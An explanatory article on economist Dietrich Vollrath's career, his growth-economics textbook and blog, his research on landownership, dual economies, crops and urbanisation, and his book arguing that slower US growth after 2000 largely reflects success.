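# Dietrich Vollrath: growth economist at the University of Houston

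## Career, the textbook with Charles Jones, and the Growth Economics Blog

Dietrich Vollrath is a professor of economics at the University of Houston who studies long-run economic growth. He co-authored the textbook *Introduction to Economic Growth* with Charles I. Jones of Stanford University, and he writes the Growth Economics Blog. He has taken positions on how agriculture and land relate to GDP per capita, which is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, divided by its population. In his book *Fully Grown* (2020), he argues that American growth slowed after 2000 mostly because of success. In 2023 he argued that artificial intelligence could not make growth explosive, with world output growing by 30% a year or more. He uses much the same tools on all three topics, and most of them are in the textbook.

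### Education and appointments

Vollrath earned a BA in economics from the University of Michigan in 1994. His University of Houston staff page, *Dr. Dietrich Vollrath*, lists an MA in 2004 and a PhD in 2005, both from Brown University. RePEc, a public database of economics research, lists Oded Galor as his adviser, and Academic Tree's *Dietrich E. Vollrath, Ph.D* gives his thesis title as "Essays on the macroeconomics of dual economies". A dual economy has a low-productivity farm sector alongside a higher-productivity modern sector.

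Galor founded unified growth theory, which tries to explain in one framework the millennia in which living standards barely moved, the take-off of the last two centuries, and the gaps that opened because countries took off at different dates. In his account, the causes can lie very far back in history, and human capital and falling fertility play a large part. Vollrath's early research has a similar scope. He wrote some of it with Galor and Omer Moav, on landownership and schooling. He also wrote two working papers with Lennart Erickson on the distribution of land, which the International Monetary Fund issued in 2004 and 2007. RePEc's *Dietrich Vollrath* lists both and places him among the top 5% of its authors on most of its citation measures.

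Vollrath has been at Houston since 2005. New York University's Marron Institute described him as an associate professor in a biography posted after the textbook's 2013 edition came out, and he was a full professor by January 2020. He has won the university's Ross Lence Teaching Award and is a fellow of the CESifo research network, which is run from Munich.

He also chaired the economics department for two terms. In 2019, the University of Houston announced that he would succeed David Papell, who had been chair for fifteen years. According to the University of Houston's *The Economics Department Thanks Dietrich Vollrath for 6 Years of Service*, the undergraduate programme doubled to about 1,000 students during his time as chair, which included the pandemic and two building moves. He summarised his achievement as "Department still exists and did not burn to the ground". He stepped down on 1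 September 2025 and Aimee Chin took over. The staff page still lists him as chair, but it is out of date, since Chin was speaking as chair when the university announced its new economics staff for autumn 2026.

### What the textbook teaches

Jones wrote the early editions of *Introduction to Economic Growth* alone, and Vollrath joined him for the third (2013). That edition starts with Robert Solow's growth model, then covers the economics of ideas, institutions, population before and after the Industrial Revolution, and natural resources. According to the publisher, W. W. Norton, the main changes in the fourth and current edition (2024) are separate chapters on the models of Solow, Paul Romer and Joseph Schumpeter, and more on recent research about innovation.

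The tool that matters most for Vollrath's later arguments is growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into the parts due to capital, to human capital and to productivity. It starts from a formula:

Y = A K^a H^(1−a)

Y is output and K is the stock of capital, such as machines and buildings. H is human capital, the amount of work a population can supply, weighted by its education and experience. The exponent a is a number between 0 and 1, and it measures how strongly output responds to capital: 1% more capital raises output by about a%. A is total factor productivity, or output per unit of all the inputs taken together. Taking logarithms and then the rate of change over time turns the product into a sum:

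growth of Y = growth of A + a × growth of K + (1−a) × growth of H

Suppose a is one third, and in some country output grows by 3% a year, capital by 3% and human capital by 0.9%. Capital then contributes 1 percentage point of growth and human capital 0.6 of a point. The remaining 1.4 points are productivity growth. Nobody observes A directly, so its growth is calculated as this remainder, and any mistake about the inputs or about a affects the result. If a were 0.4 instead, productivity growth would be 1.26 points. Vollrath has worked on this problem himself, in an October 2024 article in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* about how strongly output responds to capital and to labour.

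Economists call this formula Cobb-Douglas. It is convenient, but it is an assumption about the world. A lecturer who taught from the book at the University of Copenhagen in 2016 kept a public list of corrections, including a request to add that caveat to a statement about the Solow model.

The formula also implies Solow's best-known result, that a country cannot grow for ever by accumulating capital. If a is one third, eight times as much capital only doubles output, but it brings eight times as much wear and tear. A country that saves a fixed share of its output therefore reaches a point where all its saving goes on replacing worn-out capital and equipping new workers. From then on, output per worker rises only if A does. In a tribute to Solow at Brookings, an economist who had learned the model as an undergraduate in Turkey remembered A as a "magic productivity term". The description is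 fair, because the model does not explain where A comes from.

Romer's theory was an attempt to fill that hole. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, puts the search for new ideas by profit-seeking entrepreneurs and researchers at its centre. Ideas are nonrival: a factory that follows a blueprint leaves the blueprint just as available to every other factory. Jones's own variant is semi-endogenous growth, in which long-run productivity growth depends on growth in the number of researchers, because new ideas get harder to find. It has a compact form:

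new ideas per year = θ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A now stands for the stock of ideas, θ and λ are positive constants, and φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. A negative φ means that new ideas get harder to find because the easy ones have gone. Even when φ is zero and past discoveries have no effect, growth slows if the research team stays the same size. If the team finds 10 ideas every year, the stock grows by 10% when it is 100 and by 1% when it is 1,000. As long as φ is below 1, only a growing team can sustain the growth rate, and in the long run A grows at λn/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With λ at 1, φ at −1 and 2% more researchers each year, productivity grows by 1% a year. A country that moves a larger share of its people into research grows faster for a while and stays richer afterwards, but its growth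 rate gradually returns to where it was.

All of this treats the economy as if it made one product. Structural change is the movement of workers and spending from agriculture to manufacturing and then to services. Vollrath explained the move to services in a 2020 article for LSE Business Review. Producers became so efficient at making clothes, furniture and computers that these got cheap relative to services, and people spent much of the savings on more education, healthcare and travel.

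That outcome depends on goods and services being complements, meaning that people want them together, so when one gets cheaper, the share of spending on it falls. For example, a household might spend $100 on goods and $100 on services. If the price of goods halves and the household buys 20% more of them, its goods cost $60, which leaves $140 for services. Goods fall from 50% of its budget to 30%. If the two were easy to substitute for each other, the household would more than double its purchases of goods, and their share would rise.

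This leads to the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts towards sectors where productivity grows slowly, pulling down growth of the whole economy. It is named after William Baumol, who described the problem of services in the 1960s. If productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and 1% in services, an economy that divides its spending equally between them has productivity growth of about 2%. If spending shifts to the household's new budget of 30% goods and 70% services, growth falls to 1.6%, even though productivity in each sector still grows as fast as before.

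To explain why services lag, Vollrath uses the example of a restaurant that tries to run with half its staff. Diners notice at once because the waiter's attention is part of what they pay for, whereas someone buying a laptop cannot tell how many people it took to make it. The example fits nursing and teaching well but a bank transfer much less well, and how much of the service sector resembles the restaurant is an empirical question.

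### The Growth Economics Blog

The blog was new in May 2014, when a growth blogger at the University of Bristol who was short of time recommended it to readers as a livelier replacement. In much of it, Vollrath takes a research paper or a professional dispute and slowly works out what depends on what.

A post of June 2015, "What Assumptions Matter for Growth Theory?", is a good specimen. Romer had accused several prominent growth theorists of "mathiness", by which he meant using mathematics to blur what their models assume. Vollrath set out to find the assumptions at stake. He began from the difference between rival inputs, such as nails, which only one firm can use at a time, and nonrival ones, such as blueprints. Then he listed three statements:

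- Doubling all the rival inputs doubles output.
- The owners of nonrival inputs receive some part of output.
- Rival inputs earn their marginal product, which is what one more unit of them would add to output.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. This follows from Euler's theorem, as the growth accounting formula shows. Capital and human capital are rival, and doubling both doubles Y. One more unit of capital adds aY/K to output, so paying every unit of capital that much costs aY in total. Doing the same for human capital costs (1−a)Y. These payments add up to Y, leaving nothing for whoever came up with A.

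A theorist therefore has to drop an assumption. Romer drops the one that workers and capital earn their marginal product, because firms that own ideas have market power and pay them less than they add to output. In Vollrath's reading of the papers Romer attacked, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott had dropped the doubling assumption, while Michele Boldrin, David Levine, and Robert Lucas had dropped the assumption that ideas are paid for. Romer considers both assumptions plainly true, the first because one can always build a second identical factory and the second because some inventors do get paid. His charge of mathiness was that these economists had hidden which assumption they dropped.

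In *The Assumptions in Growth Theory*, Romer called the trilemma "crystal clear" and told his readers to read the post before his own. He went further than Vollrath, adding that Boldrin and Levine also claim that capacity limits let them avoid the marginal-product condition in a competitive market. He predicted that opponents, once cornered, would deny that nonrival goods exist. Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, reprinted long extracts in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015) and called Vollrath "very patient and clever".

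Praise from Romer and DeLong counts for a little less than it seems to, because Romer was a party to the quarrel and DeLong said he was broadly on Romer's side. The verdict of David Andolfatto (2015) probably counts for more, since he is a macroeconomist who was openly puzzled about the basis for Romer's charges but still thought that Vollrath had "a reasonable take" on them. The hostile response, on the blog EconoSpeak (2015), was that Vollrath and Romer had both skipped the main assumption, the analogy between an economy and a growing organism, which Simon Kuznets had warned against in 1947. That may be a fair complaint about the word "growth", but it doesn't affect the trilemma, because the algebra holds whichever word is used.

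Vollrath followed up with a post on how economists use mathematics in general. He set Romer's motives aside as irrelevant, though some people had told him this was "hopelessly naive". Romer noticed his point that decorative mathematics wastes the reader's effort. In *Needs More Math Needs More Cowbell*, Romer admitted that he had not thought enough about this and turned it into a working rule. Economists should presume that a paper needs no mathematical theory until its author shows what the theory adds, and they should refuse to consider any theory that a reader cannot check.

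Other posts are closer to Vollrath's own research. In June 2016 he wrote about a paper by Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong on whether the wealth of nations goes back to 1000 BC. They scored ethnic groups on their use of particular technologies at various dates, giving a group 1 if it had a technology such as paper or steel in 1500 and 0 if it did not. They averaged the scores and adjusted them for later migration, since a country's people today may descend from groups that lived elsewhere in 1500. The 1500 scores predicted about half of the variation in countries' incomes in 2002.

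Vollrath cautioned that prediction is weaker than explanation, and he did not think that owning wagons in 1500 makes a country rich now. The old technology is more likely a sign of some lasting difference in culture or institutions. But a strong prediction from so far back implies that at least some of the causes must be that old. DeLong (2016), in *Must-Read*, quoted the post at length and credited Vollrath with "teaching the world a masterclass" in long-run growth.

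By April 2017 the blog was at Vollrath's own site, growthecon.com, and he had started to sort it into topic pages for possible use in his classes, a job he called "intellectual housecleaning". Each page gathers his posts on a question with outside articles and some academic references. In *Should-Read*, DeLong (2017) copied the list of topics, which included the productivity slowdown, robots and jobs, whether manufacturing is special, whether reforms can raise growth, and whether growth harms the environment.

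On 14 June 2023 he moved the blog to Substack, a newsletter platform, promising to take Solow "seriously. Very seriously." The next day he published three posts that applied growth accounting to Europe. According to the summary reproduced by the newsletter directory Reletter, productivity growth had fallen more dramatically there than in the United States. He published a follow-up on the labour force on 30 June and the post on AI and explosive growth on 11 July. The July post was still the newest entry on the front page of Vollrath's *Economic Growth Blog* in September 2025. He continued to publish elsewhere, including a column on Keynes for the journal *Intereconomics* in December 2023 and the article on capital and labour the following year. When he left the chair, the university said he was returning to research, teaching and blogging.

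## Research on land, farming and why countries grew apart

Most of Vollrath's academic work is in comparative development, the study of why countries differ in income and how far back in history the causes lie. His papers often focus on farming, including who owns the land, how many people work it and what they grow. Farming employs a large share of workers in poor countries and very few in rich ones. That pattern does not establish cause and effect, and the papers vary a good deal in how well they do so.

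### Large estates and late schools

*Inequality in Landownership, the Emergence of Human-Capital Promoting Institutions* (Galor, Moav and Vollrath, 2009) argues that large landowners delayed public education because educated workers would have left the land. It is Vollrath's most cited article, with 481 citations on EconPapers' *Details about Dietrich Vollrath*.

Their model has two sectors. Farms combine land with labour, and literacy doesn't raise a farmhand's output. Factories combine physical and human capital according to the Cobb–Douglas formula, so schooling raises what a factory worker produces. Each generation goes to school when young, works when older and leaves a fixed share of its income to its children. The government can tax these bequests to pay for schools, and the untaxed part becomes physical capital.

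Workers move freely, so farms and factories have to pay the same. Better schools raise factory pay, which draws workers off the land until farm wages catch up, and the landowner's rent falls. The tax rate that maximises the country's output also maximises wages and the after-tax return on capital, but it minimises rent. Workers and factory owners therefore want the same schools, and only people who live mainly on rent object.

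A special case in the paper, in which each plot needs exactly one worker, shows the conflict clearly. Suppose capital earns a third of manufacturing output. Every extra dollar of that output raises the country's total wages by a dollar and its capital income by 33 cents, and cuts rents by 33 cents. If landowners are 10% of the population and own 10% of the capital, they gain 10 cents in wages and 3 cents on capital but lose 33 cents in rent, which leaves them 20 cents worse off. They would need to own 70% of the capital to break even. If landowners were 40% of the population and still owned 10% of the capital, they would gain 10 cents as a group.

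In the model, landowners have a veto over schooling, an assumption Galor and colleagues admit is crude. Landowners give up the veto once their stake in the rest of the economy outweighs their rents. Growth hastens this because they accumulate capital while land's share of income shrinks. In Britain, rent fell from 5% of national income in 1867 to under 0.5% in the early 1970s. Landowners keep the veto longer where land is more concentrated, and under some conditions they never give it up. A land-rich country with few owners can therefore start ahead of a land-poor country of small farms and later fall behind it.

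The argument also assumes that families hold on to their land, since in a free market for land everyone could own a little and no landed class would exist. It further assumes that landowners cannot tax the gains from schooling for themselves. If they could, they would accept the schools and take a share of those gains.

Galor and colleagues tested the link on the American high-school movement, the rapid spread of secondary education in the first half of the twentieth century. In 1900 Alabama spent $3.16 per child on education and Massachusetts $44.57, both in 1920 dollars. To measure concentration, the three economists counted how many of a state's largest farms it took to cover 20% of its farmland in 1880, then tracked the share held by the same number of largest farms in later years. In Wisconsin, the largest 15,145 farms held 20% of farmland in 1880, 16% in 1900 and 12% in 1920. The economists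 then checked whether states where this share fell furthest raised school spending most over the following twenty years.

Across 79 observations from 41 states, spending per child was 21–27% higher where large farms' share of the land was 10 percentage points lower, with or without adjustments for income, urbanisation and the black share of the population. By this estimate, Vermont would have spent 25% more per child if its large farms had held as small a share of the land as California's, closing more than a third of the spending gap between the two states in 1940.

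Some third factor might have driven both changes, so they also isolated the part of the change in landholding that could be predicted from climate and the cotton price. Cotton favoured large farms, and its price relative to corn halved between 1880 and 1940, so large farms should have declined most where the climate suited cotton. With this method, the estimated effect of a 10-point difference rises from 23% to 32%.

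But the cotton states were in the South, which was catching up from a very low base for many reasons. Allowing each state its own trend in spending makes the estimated effect larger but much less certain. The measure is also flawed because the census counted farms, not owners, and treated a tenant's plot as a farm. The share of the largest farms in the South fell from 20% in 1880 to 8% in 1920, but part of that fall may reflect plantations that landlords still owned but had divided among sharecroppers.

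The best-known rival explanation, from the economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff, also starts with crops and inequality, but its central conflict is between a ruling elite and everyone else. In their account, the elite restricted voting and schooling to keep its power, and schools arrive when it loses control, whereas in the model landowners can come to support schooling for purely financial reasons. The American test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict worse schools where estates are large.

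South Korea's history also doesn't show whether concentrated land ownership may have held back schools because of what landowners wanted or because of how much power they had. Its land reform raised the number of owner-farmers from 349,000 in 1949 to 1.8 million in 1950, and education rose from 8% of government spending in 1948 to about 15% in 1960. But a reform like that changes both at once. The evidence is fairly good that concentrated land ownership held back schools, but much weaker on why.

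### Are too many workers on the farm?

A country may also be poor because many of its workers are in the wrong sector. In a dual economy, people produce more when they move from farms to factories, yet many stay on farms. In *How important are dual economy effects for aggregate productivity?* (2009), Vollrath set out to measure how much this lowers a country's overall productivity.

The calculation compares marginal products. If one more worker adds $1,000 of output on a farm and $5,000 in a factory, moving a worker from the farm to the factory raises national output by $4,000. The gain shrinks as more people move, because farms become less crowded and factories more so, and it disappears when the marginal products are equal. Vollrath estimated marginal products for 42 countries from data on each sector's output, workers, capital and schooling. He had no figures for the return to schooling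 on farms, so he set it at half the industrial return.

Bengtsson (2023) reports in a Swedish summary, *Duala ekonomier och inkomstskillnader mellan länder*, that the marginal product in industry was 1.7 times that in farming in Australia and 16.8 times in Kenya. Measured per unit of human capital, the ratios were 1.0 and 12.3. If Malawi, Kenya and Zimbabwe moved physical and human capital to where it was most productive, their national incomes would be 2 to 2.5 times as high. Vollrath concluded that misallocation accounts for roughly a third of the differences in income per head among the 42 countries, and for as much as four fifths of their differences in total factor productivity.

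An efficient economy can still have a large farm workforce. Course notes that jhconning posted under the title *Volrath (2009) “How important are dual economy effects…”* compare two imaginary countries, both efficient. The rich one is twice as productive in farming and ten times as productive in manufacturing, and its output also responds differently to labour. The efficient share of workers on farms is 8% in the rich country and 88% in the poor one. The case for waste depends on the gap in marginal products between the sectors, and on whether the data measure it properly. Vollrath found gaps in Austria and Italy too, and thought they might come from policies that keep people in farming or from errors in measuring output, labour or capital.

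Five years later, Vollrath (2014) got a far smaller estimate in *The efficiency of human capital allocations in developing countries*, which used the wages of individual workers in 14 countries. Removing every wage gap between sectors would raise output by less than 5% in most of them, even assuming that workers with the same measured skills were equally able. Once he allowed for reasonable differences in unmeasured skill, the gain fell well below 3%, too little to explain much of the income gap with the United States.

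The first paper estimates the effect of moving both machines and people, while the second considers moving only people. Wage data are also a poor guide to the earnings of family farmers, who do not pay themselves wages. Even so, these differences do not easily explain the gap between a doubling of income and a gain of 3%. Much of that gap probably comes from what national accounts miss about workers.

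If the most able people leave the village, the city looks more productive partly because of who lives there, and moving the remaining farmers to the city would raise productivity much less than the average gap between the two suggests. In *Wages, Human Capital, and Structural Transformation*, Berthold Herrendorf and Todd Schoellman measured this sorting in thirteen countries, from India and Indonesia to Canada and the United States. They found that differences in human capital, including skills that surveys do not record, explained most of the wage gap between farming and other work.

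*Labor productivity and employment gaps in Sub-Saharan Africa* covers four countries and attributes at least half of the gap in output per worker between farming and other work to the shorter hours people spend farming. An hour outside farming returned about 1.4 times as much as an hour on the farm. If a worker outside farming also works twice as many hours, the annual gap is 2.8 to 1, but moving an hour of work out of farming gains only 40%.

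Brummund (2017) compared farm plots with non-farm businesses run by the same households in Malawi, one of the countries with the most to gain in Vollrath's 2009 estimates. Labour's marginal product was consistently higher in the businesses. But for households that ran both in the same year, he could not reject the hypothesis that they divided their labour efficiently. This does not show that they did, but it suggests that the large gap in Malawi lies more between households than within them.

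Gollin, Lagakos and colleagues recently defended the view that the productivity gap between farming and other work is real. In *The Dynamics of Agricultural Productivity Gaps* (2025), they used censuses from 68 countries between 1970 and 2017 to compare output per worker outside farming with output per worker in it. For example, if farming has 60% of the workers and 30% of the output, the ratio is 3.5. The gap should close as people leave farming. It fell in Tanzania from nearly 12 to about 5, but it widened in China and India, and on average it has hardly changed since the 1980s.

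They explain this with a model of trading economies in which only 2% of people can change sector in each period. In many countries, productivity grew faster outside farming, which reopened the gap as fast as migration closed it. They calibrated the model on export data, which are independent of the output and employment figures. Its predicted changes in the gap have a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. If the gap were only an error in the accounts, it would be unlikely to match predictions based on exports so closely. But the model assumes that people can't move freely, so this result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from sorting.

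In *Human Capital Misallocation and Output per Worker Differences*, Trenczek and Wacker dropped the usual assumption of a Cobb–Douglas production function. Using data from 39 countries, they estimated that physical and human capital replace each other less easily than that function implies. If so, each extra worker in a factory adds less output unless machines are added too.

The farm gap looks real, but Vollrath's 2014 figure is probably a better estimate than his 2009 one of the gains from moving today's workers between sectors. If so, a poor country's larger problem is low productivity within each sector.

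### Crops, climate and the pace of leaving the land

Better farming usually helps people leave the land because fewer farmers are needed to grow the same food, but Vollrath has complicated this in two ways. In *The Dual Economy in Long-run Development* (2008), farm productivity growth worsens the inefficiency of a dual economy and slows long-run growth. The gap between sectors in that paper arises because farm and city families differ in how far they can separate decisions about children from decisions about work. In other papers on the subject, he studies how tightly land limits output, which depends on the crop.

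Farm output can be written much like the textbook formula:

farm output = A X^γ L^(1−γ)

X is land, L is the number of farm workers and A is farm productivity. The exponent γ is land's share in production, so 1% more land raises output by γ%. When γ is high, extra workers on the same land add little output, but when it is low, as in rice growing, many more people can work the same land before output per worker drops much.

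In a country that grows all its own food, has a constant population and needs the same harvest every year, 2% annual growth in agricultural productivity (A) allows the number of farm workers to fall by 2%/(1−γ) a year, where γ is the land share. If γ is 0.2, the farm workforce can shrink by 2.5% a year and halve in about 28 years. If γ is 0.5, it can shrink by 4% a year and halve in 17 to 18 years. A higher land share speeds up structural change because the harvest falls less when workers leave.

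Tight land magnifies bad shocks as well as good ones. If productivity stands still and the population grows by 2% a year, the country needs 2.5% more farm workers each year in the first case and 4% more in the second.

Vollrath first used this idea to compare Asia and Europe before the Industrial Revolution, in *The agricultural basis of comparative development* (2011). In a Malthusian economy, where population growth eventually cancels any gain in living standards, rice supports more people per acre than wheat but leaves them poorer and keeps more of them on farms. He calculated that a difference of 10 percentage points in agriculture's labour intensity could account for a large part of the gap in income and industrialisation between the two regions. He assumed that both regions had the same productivity within each sector and equally efficient markets. The result shows that crops could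 have had this effect but doesn't prove that they did, because differences in states, trade and marriage customs could have produced a similar gap.

Later work looked for the effect in modern data. In *The Effect of Agricultural Technology on the Speed of Development*, Markus Eberhardt and Vollrath (2018) estimated how output responds to farm labour in different climates, and what this implies for how fast workers leave farming. In *The Role of Land in Temperate and Tropical Agriculture*, T. Ryan Johnson and Vollrath (2020) inferred land's share, γ, from where people live. If farmers can move between neighbouring districts, they crowd onto better land until they earn no more there than elsewhere. Land that is 10% more productive ends up with 21% more workers per acre if γ is 0.5, and 61% more if γ is 0.2. Johnson and Vollrath could therefore estimate γ from how strongly rural density rises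 with land quality, and they found that land limits output more tightly in temperate farming than in tropical farming.

The effect of climate is hard to isolate because tropical countries also have more disease and a different colonial history, either of which could slow the move out of farming. Even the simpler claim that better harvests free workers to leave farming is hard to establish. *Fertilizing growth* associates an extra half-ton in crop yields with a farm share of the workforce that is 1.65 percentage points lower five years later, but the estimate is smaller and no longer statistically significant with controls for government consumption and fertility.

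Trade weakens the mechanism further, because a country that can import grain needs fewer of its own people to farm. When Gollin and colleagues removed trade from their model, its predictions for many countries fit the data much less well. The crop argument is therefore most convincing for the centuries before cheap grain shipping and for countries that still grow most of their own food.

### Cities without factories

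Workers who leave farming need not end up in industry. In *Urbanization with and without industrialization* (2016), Douglas Gollin, Remi Jedwab and Vollrath studied 116 developing countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that those with larger natural-resource exports were more urban.

Their explanation is based on how people spend the income from resources. A country that sells oil can import food and manufactured goods, but it can't import haircuts, restaurant meals or most government services. As incomes rise, people want more of these services, and the workers who provide them gather in cities. They call these places consumption cities, where people work mainly in services for local customers, while production cities depend more on manufacturing. Because consumption cities can grow without much manufacturing, a high urban share is a poor indicator that a country has industrialised. Consumption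 cities in resource exporters also did worse on several measures of welfare.

Household demand may not be the only reason resource money draws people to cities. Governments that control the money often spend it in the capital, which would draw people there whatever households wanted to buy. Economists are still studying whether resource rents drive urbanisation at all, and RePEc lists a 2026 article on the question in the *Journal of Development Economics*.

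Vollrath also co-wrote a second explanation of urbanization in poor countries, one that doesn't depend on a resource boom. For most of history, death rates in cities were so high that cities needed a constant flow of migrants to avoid shrinking. After the Second World War, urban death rates in poor countries fell steeply while birth rates stayed high, and cities began to grow because births outnumbered deaths. *The Urban Mortality Transition and Poor-Country Urbanization* (Jedwab and Vollrath, 2019) presents a model in which people choose between the countryside, formal city districts and informal settlements. In the model, safer cities attract people, but faster population growth also crowds every location, and informal settlements absorb the extra people most easily.

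In simulations fitted to a sample of poor countries, the fall in urban mortality could have doubled the urban share of the population between 1950 and 2005. About a third of the effect came from the attraction of healthier cities and the rest from population growth. The results depend on how easily shanty towns can expand in the model. Unlike the 2016 paper, they explain how cities could grow so much in countries with neither factories nor oil.

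### Farming and individualism

His most recent paper on agriculture extends the argument from income to culture. In *Agrarian Origins of Individualism and Collectivism*, Martin Fiszbein, Yeonha Jung and Vollrath (2022) asked whether crops that need a lot of labour made American communities less individualistic. They calculated each county's labour intensity from the crops it grew around 1900 and the labour each crop required, and measured individualism by the share of children with uncommon names. Counties one standard deviation higher in labour intensity were 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations lower in individualism.

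People might have picked places that suited their temperament, so the three also used crop differences caused by climate. They looked at changes within counties too, as machines replaced farm workers and as the boll weevil, a beetle, ruined cotton. These comparisons make it harder to attribute the whole result to the first settlers' character, though families could still have moved in response to the same changes. Baby names are also a narrow measure of culture.

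The only later research article that RePEc lists for Vollrath is the 2024 one on capital and labour, which is not about farming.

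## The argument that slow American growth is a sign of success

In his research on poor countries, Vollrath studies how workers move out of agriculture. *Fully Grown* is about the United States, which made that shift long ago and now spends most of its income on services. US GDP per capita grew by 2.25% a year from 1950 to 2000, but by 1% a year from 2000 to 2016. Income per head doubles in about 31 years at the first rate and 70 years at the second. Vollrath argues that most of this 1.25-point slowdown is a by-product of high living standards.

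### Where the 1.25 points went

Vollrath begins by applying growth accounting to output per head. The table uses figures from slides he showed at a webinar in January 2021, with human capital split into its four parts.

| Contribution to growth of GDP per capita (points a year) | 1950–2000 | 2000–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical capital | −0.22 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Human capital: education | 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.39 |
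| Human capital: experience | 0.05 | 0.08 | +0.03 |
| Human capital: workers per head of population | 0.45 | −0.35 | −0.80 |
| Human capital: hours per worker | −0.25 | −0.19 | +0.06 |
| Productivity | 1.51 | 1.26 | −0.25 |
| GDP per capita (rounded) | 2.25 | 1.00 | −1.25 |

The baby boomers and large numbers of women joined the workforce in the late twentieth century, so the number of workers grew faster than the population. After 2000 the boomers began to retire, and the generations behind them were too small to sustain that growth. The resulting fall of 0.80 matches the amount of the slowdown that Vollrath ultimately attributes to smaller families and ageing.

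He attributes another 0.20 to the Baumol effect, as spending shifted from goods to services. One can isolate this effect by changing each sector's share of spending while holding its productivity growth fixed. Clancy points out in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown* that productivity growth also slowed within various sectors.

The last two estimates are rougher. New firms bring new ideas and push out unproductive ones, and workers who change jobs usually move to better-paid and more productive work. Both kinds of turnover slowed after 2000, which Vollrath estimates reduced growth by 0.15 percentage points. He attributes another 0.10 points to Americans moving less often to more productive places. In each case, the loss depends on the gain from a typical move and on how much rarer moves have become. Mike Jakeman, in *The upside of slow growth* in strategy+business, thought these minor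 causes were too small to measure accurately.

Other figures for human capital are larger because they cover more. All four parts together fell by 1.11 points, from 0.96 to −0.15, which is why Vollrath says human capital explains the vast majority of the slowdown while reviewers say two-thirds. In a 2020 article, Vollrath wrote of a demographic boost of about 1.25 points that later disappeared. That figure includes the boomers' better schooling, and it compares growth around 1990, near the peak of the boom, with growth just after the Second World War, rather than comparing the averages of the two periods.

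The final division doesn't quite match the table, however. The slowdown in education, worth 0.39, isn't listed separately, and the three smaller items add up to 0.45 although productivity growth fell by only 0.25. The total is still correct because the changes in capital, education, experience and hours, which the list omits, add up to the 0.20 difference. The list is best read as a rough breakdown.

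The results also depend on the weight given to human capital. In the textbook formula, 1% more human capital adds (1−a)% to output, or about 0.67% if a is one third. In Vollrath's figures it adds the full 1%. That fits a common version of growth accounting that measures capital relative to output, on the reasoning that a country with fewer workers also builds fewer machines for them. With the textbook weights, the 0.80 attributed to human capital would shrink to about 0.53, and slower growth of capital, which looks irrelevant in the table, would account for about a third of a point.

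### Why he counts it as success

Vollrath attributes the smaller families to wider access to college, the opening of many professions to women, higher wages and better contraception. With these changes, many women chose to marry later and have fewer children. He also counts the shift to services as a success, because efficient factories made it possible and people still buy more goods than before.

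His test for success is whether anyone would reverse these changes to get the growth back. A country could destroy half its cars, couches and houses, and spending would quickly shift back to goods, where productivity grows faster. It could also restrict contraception and push women out of work, which would produce extra workers twenty years later. He expects readers to refuse both. The test is persuasive about those two policies, but it is weak evidence about the slowdown as a whole, which had several causes, some of which people might be glad to reverse.

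John Edwards (2020) raises one such case in *Is this the secret of successful slowing?*, noting that the share of Americans aged 15 to 64 in the workforce fell by more than four percentage points between 2000 and 2020. Had it held steady, the workforce would have been 5% larger. That is about 0.25 percentage points of growth a year over the two decades, a sizeable part of the slowdown Vollrath attributes to family size and ageing. Edwards blames some of the fall in participation on recessions and on a failure to prepare former factory workers for other jobs. Nintil's sympathetic *Comments on 'Fully Grown'* anticipates another objection, that people may want larger families than they have.

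Newer research challenges the idea that low birth rates slow growth. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott, whose work is introduced in MIT's *Baby busts and GDP booms* (2026), found that lower birth rates raise income per worker without reducing total output. When workers are scarce, firms invest in labour-saving technology. According to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?*, a birth rate one percentage point lower is associated with total factor productivity growth about 15 log points higher over 30 years, or half a log point a year.

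If that effect is causal, Vollrath's accounting overstates the drag from small families, because it counts the missing workers in one row and the productivity gains that resulted from their absence in another. Without those gains, productivity growth would have slowed more than his table suggests. But 30 years may be too short to test his argument, because American births began to fall around 1960 and the wave of retirements came more than forty years later.

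The last two items on his list, lower firm turnover and lower geographic mobility, are hard to describe as successes, and Vollrath seems to agree. His slides put them under "Failures(?)", and he names restrictive zoning, which raises housing costs in productive cities, as a possible real failure. Clancy suggests that both declines may have more benign causes. Slower population growth leaves fewer spare workers for new firms to hire, so lower firm turnover may be another result of smaller families. People may also move less because they have stronger local ties. In Los Angeles, the share of US-born residents who came from California rose from 20% in 1960 to 71% in 2010. Even if both items are failures, they account for only a fifth of the slowdown.

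### The case for failure

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University made the best-known argument that something did go wrong. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, cars and telephones transformed life after the Civil War, that a country can introduce them only once, and that nothing since has had a comparable effect.

Vollrath replies that technology differs from productivity. A better camera is new technology, but productivity rises only when the economy gets more output from its workers and capital, so technology can advance quickly while productivity growth slows. He also finds that productivity growth fell too little for weak innovation to be the main cause of the slowdown. But he shares Gordon's doubt that self-driving cars or 3D printing will raise growth as much as the car and the telephone did.

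Gordon and Vollrath are partly explaining different slowdowns. Gordon dates the major slowdown to around 1970, whereas Vollrath compares growth after 2000 with an average that mixes the fast 1950s and 1960s with the slower decades that followed. Vollrath's figures therefore can't refute Gordon's account of what happened after 1970.

Vollrath measures growth per head, while many economists who study innovation use output per hour, which largely removes the effect of having fewer workers. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, found that slower growth of total factor productivity was the proximate cause of the slowdown in labour productivity in the mid-2000s. Vollrath's slides instead suggest that productivity growth rose, since their figures of 1.10% for 2000–2008 and 1.26% for 2000–2016 imply about 1.4% after 2008. The difference in measures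 may explain some of this conflict, but probably not all of it.

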